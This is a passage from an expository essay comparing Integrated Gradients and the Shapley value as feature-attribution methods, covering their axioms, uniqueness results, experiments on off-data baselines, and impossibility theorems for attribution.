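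Both methods obey the rule in the running example. If x₁ rises from 5 to 6, its credit rises from 180 to 294 under IG and from 170 to 279 under the Shapley value. IG breaks the rule for two electrical resistors in parallel, whose combined resistance, x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), never falls when either resistance increases. With 1 ohm each, the combined resistance is 0.5 ohms, and from a baseline of zeros both methods credit each resistor with 0.25. Increasing the first resistor to 5 ohms raises the combined resistance to 0.83 and that resistor's Shapley value to 0.42, but lowers its IG credit to 0.14. IG's figure is defensible because the combined resistance now barely responds to the larger resistor, but it is odd if one reads the attribution as the amount that resistor added.

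Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is all zeros, each feature's credit is proportional to its value. In the running example, IG satisfies this rule by giving both features 36 per unit, while the Shapley value violates it by giving x₁ 34 per unit and x₂ 46.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the idea with investments. If the return depends only on the total number of dollars invested, every dollar should earn the same. Suppose one investor puts in 5 dollars and another puts in 1, and the return is the cube of the total. The Shapley value gives the larger investor 170 dollars. If that investor registered as five investors with 1 dollar each, all six investors would be interchangeable and get 36 dollars each, so the five would get 180 together.

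A credit model might likewise record a person's debts in one field or in five. If the model uses only their total, IG gives the debts the same combined attribution either way, but the Shapley value generally doesn't. IG's attributions can change when a feature is re-expressed on a nonlinear scale, whereas the Shapley value's depend on how finely someone divided the data into fields.

Proportionality is less convincing when the contributions differ in kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge this, and say the axiom seems at first glance more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. But when combined with the requirement that linear changes of units not affect the attributions, it applies to any model that depends only on a weighted sum of its features, such as a single neuron in a neural network.

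No method can have both demand monotonicity and proportionality (also called average cost pricing). In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) consider methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to participants who don't affect the cost. They prove that the only such methods satisfying demand monotonicity and indifference to units are averages over orderings, possibly with unequal weights. They also prove that the only one satisfying proportionality and indifference to units is the Aumann-Shapley method, IG's counterpart in economics.

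Sundararajan and Najmi extend these results to models. Costs never fall when demand rises, but a model's output can fall when a feature increases. They therefore add a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, then subtract that function's attributions, which are the same under both methods. They conclude that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity, symmetry, linearity, zero attribution for unused features and invariance to units. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is IG.

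Which method is unique therefore depends on which of the two properties one requires. Ward and colleagues consider such uniqueness claims irrelevant to most machine-learning applications, because people rarely choose either property with their own problem in mind.

### Other ways to single out IG

Earlier uniqueness proofs for IG had gaps, some of which came from applying cost-sharing results to models that work differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four characterizations of IG. One repairs the argument from proportionality by also requiring that no attribution be negative when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the explained input. Another shows that IG is the only method that uses a single route that never turns back, treats interchangeable features equally, and gives the same attributions after linear changes of units. That second result supports IG only if one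 already wants a method that uses a single route.

A third characterization uses the rule that if feature i's slope is nowhere greater than feature j's, then i's credit per unit of change must not be greater than j's. In the running example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the credits per unit must also be equal, which happens only under IG. The Shapley value obeys a weaker version of the rule, which compares the same feature in two different models.

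The fourth starts from IG's rule of dividing the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this more equitable than the Shapley value's equal split, which they call naive. But the exponents depend on how the data are stored. If the data set contains x₁¹⁰⁰ as a feature, the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is a product of two features, and IG also divides the credit equally.

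Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organization, applies IG to the hidden layers of networks. A hidden layer has no natural axes, so the same activity can be described in rotated coordinates. The post adds an axiom that in coordinates where all the activity lies along one axis, that coordinate should get all the credit. It concludes that only the straight line satisfies this axiom.

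The proof assumes that the other routes stay where they were under the old axes. If one recomputes the Shapley value under the new axes, it passes too, because only one coordinate changes. A better argument for IG is that its results under different axes are consistent with each other. If one describes the running example by the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, both methods give the sum all 216, or 36 for each of its 6 units. One unit of x₁ or x₂ adds one unit to the sum, so each should also get 36 per unit. IG gives both 36, but the Shapley value gives them 34 and 46.

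Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the axioms to choose a method for a given context.

### Blends and patchworks

IG runs the model on blends of the baseline and the explained input, while the Shapley value uses inputs that take some features from one and the rest from the other.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, the baseline is a person of 150 cm and 50 kg, and the explained input is a person of 190 cm and 95 kg. Halfway along the straight line between them is an ordinary person of 170 cm and 72.5 kg. The Shapley value instead uses the model's outputs for 190 cm with 50 kg and 150 cm with 95 kg, and the training data may contain nobody like either. Training does little to determine the model's output for such people, so two models that agree on everyone in the data can have different Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues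 speculated in 2017 that this could distort attributions.

If blends of realistic inputs are always realistic, the line never leaves the realistic region, while the corners may lie far outside it.

### Ward and colleagues' experiment

Ward and colleagues tested how much this matters. They drew 300 points from each of two normal distributions, centered at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stretched along the diagonal, so that the two features usually rise together. A formula gave the probability that each point belonged to the second of two classes. They trained a forest of randomized decision trees to predict the class, and explained its predictions for 20 points on the diagonal. Trees have no usable gradients, so they used Generalized Integrated Gradients as the line-based method. For both this method and the Shapley value, they used each of the 600 points as a baseline and averaged the attributions.

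They then added 25, 100 or 200 background points to the training data, spread evenly over a wider area, and retrained the forest. The baselines were still the original 600 points.

| Background points | Shapley value | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | features about equal | features about equal |
| 25 | feature 1 begins to get more credit | smaller shift toward feature 1 |
| 100 | feature 1 gets over 2 times as much at most | little further change |
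| 200 | feature 1 gets up to 6 times as much | fairly stable |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the paths the methods take. The orderings pass through regions with hardly any data, where a few new points can change the forest's predictions a lot. The straight line runs between the two clouds, where the original points already determine the predictions. They recommend the straight line unless there is a more meaningful path, because it will almost always stay closer to the data. All three worked at Zest AI, which developed Generalized Integrated Gradients, and they chose the formula to bring out the difference between the methods.

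The formula itself suggests another reading. The probability of the second class is

½ + ½ tanh( 8( x₁ + x₂ − 1 + (4x₁ − 2)¹¹ ) )

When x₁ is close to ½, the eleventh power is negligible and the class depends on the sum of the two features. Farther from ½, the power is so large that x₁ alone determines the class. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the probability rises from 0 to 1. Switching only x₁ raises it to 1, and switching only x₂ leaves it at 0, so the Shapley values of the true formula are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. IG gives each feature about 0.5, because the straight line between the points crosses from one class to the other near the middle, where the features matter equally.

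The forest learned from the background points what the formula does away from the diagonal, and its Shapley values moved toward those of the true formula. The equal split with no background points was largely luck. Ward and colleagues attribute it to how trees happen to extrapolate, and warn that other kinds of model might do worse.

This doesn't make the Shapley value the better explanation. The corner (1, 0) is about 3.5 standard deviations from the diagonal, so a sample of 600 points will usually contain none that far out. If such inputs never occur, a user may not care that x₁ alone would decide the class there. But for someone who could change feature 1 without changing feature 2, this effect of x₁ is the most important fact about the model.

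The experiment is also a limited test of stability. Ward and colleagues plausibly expect the Shapley values to depend heavily on which 25 background points are drawn, but they report only one draw of each size. Many draws of 25 would show how much each method varies between models trained on equally good data.

Their message is that one should interpret attributions in light of the path, not that one method is better. The Shapley value is the right choice if it is meaningful to switch one feature completely at each step, and the straight line is right if it is meaningful to move gradually. Another option is to use the most probable sequence of steps from the baseline to the input, if one knows how likely each step is.

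### When half a feature means nothing

Ward and colleagues point out that adding half a player to a sports team makes no sense. They consider this a minor issue in machine learning because most variables are continuous, but many variables are discrete.

A genotype, for example, records whether a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a genetic variant. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) objects that IG's line passes through combinations with no support in the data. Rounding each value to a valid genotype doesn't solve this, because the resulting combination across variants may still be one that nobody in the data has.

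With text, a point halfway between a row of zeros and a word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Removing whole words, as the Shapley value does, can leave a readable sentence. Removing "not" from "not a good film", for example, leaves "a good film", and the change in the model's output shows what "not" contributed.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found distortions from both kinds of input in tests with two features. They placed a small bump in a function and moved it in a circle around the baseline while recording the attributions at (1, 1). The bump was always far from (1, 1), but IG's attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed IG's straight line. SHAP, which averages over the data instead of using one baseline, produced patterns aligned with the axes. In a function that is the same in every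 direction, splitting each feature's switch into smaller steps weakened these patterns. Murphy and Shrestha use the results to support their own method, which averages the model's output over a cloud of inputs that gradually narrows to the explained one.

Other researchers replace the straight line with paths that keep the inputs realistic. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such methods. One starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, and another uses an image generator to produce realistic images along the path. All of these paths preserve completeness, but a path that isn't straight can lose other properties. Sarpong and Commey note that Guided IG, which chooses its path from the model's slopes, no longer guarantees equal credit for interchangeable features.

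One can also keep the inputs realistic by building the Shapley value from observed data, as cohort Shapley does. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven all got nonzero attributions. A tiny amount of random noise is enough to make every value in the data unique, and then only the explained patient matches on any feature. The first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same attribution. Baseline Shapley correctly gives the unused features zero, but it runs the model on patchworks of the patient's values and baseline values.

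### Questions that neither method answers

Even a perfect match with the Shapley value may not help answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including IG and the Shapley value, can do no better than guessing at some common tasks.

One such task is to tell from a feature's attribution whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The single-feature models f = x and g = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the explained input x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.88. An applicant told that income contributed positively to a loan score therefore can't conclude that a higher income would raise the score.

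A zero attribution is no more informative. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets zero attribution, but the output is falling steeply at x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but those values alone don't support that conclusion.

The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the explained input. For any rule that uses only the attributions, the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, which coin flipping also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline is outside the neighborhood of the input and that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

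A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. One test was whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range, and another was whether attributions could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular data, the plain gradient at the explained input did much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

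These tasks concern small changes near the explained input, whereas IG and the Shapley value divide up the change from a baseline that may be far away. Completeness is part of the problem because, with one feature, it forces the attribution to equal the output at the explained input minus the output at the baseline, so the attribution can't also convey the slope. A commenter on Apollo Research's post doubts that completeness is desirable for this kind of use. Someone defends it in a reply, arguing that attributions need some fixed scale.

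For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values in that range detect such an effect with at least 92% probability and never give a false alarm. This takes far less computation than 50 steps of IG, and it tests for an effect that even exact Shapley values can't settle. Checking ten features that may change together takes about 20,000 runs.
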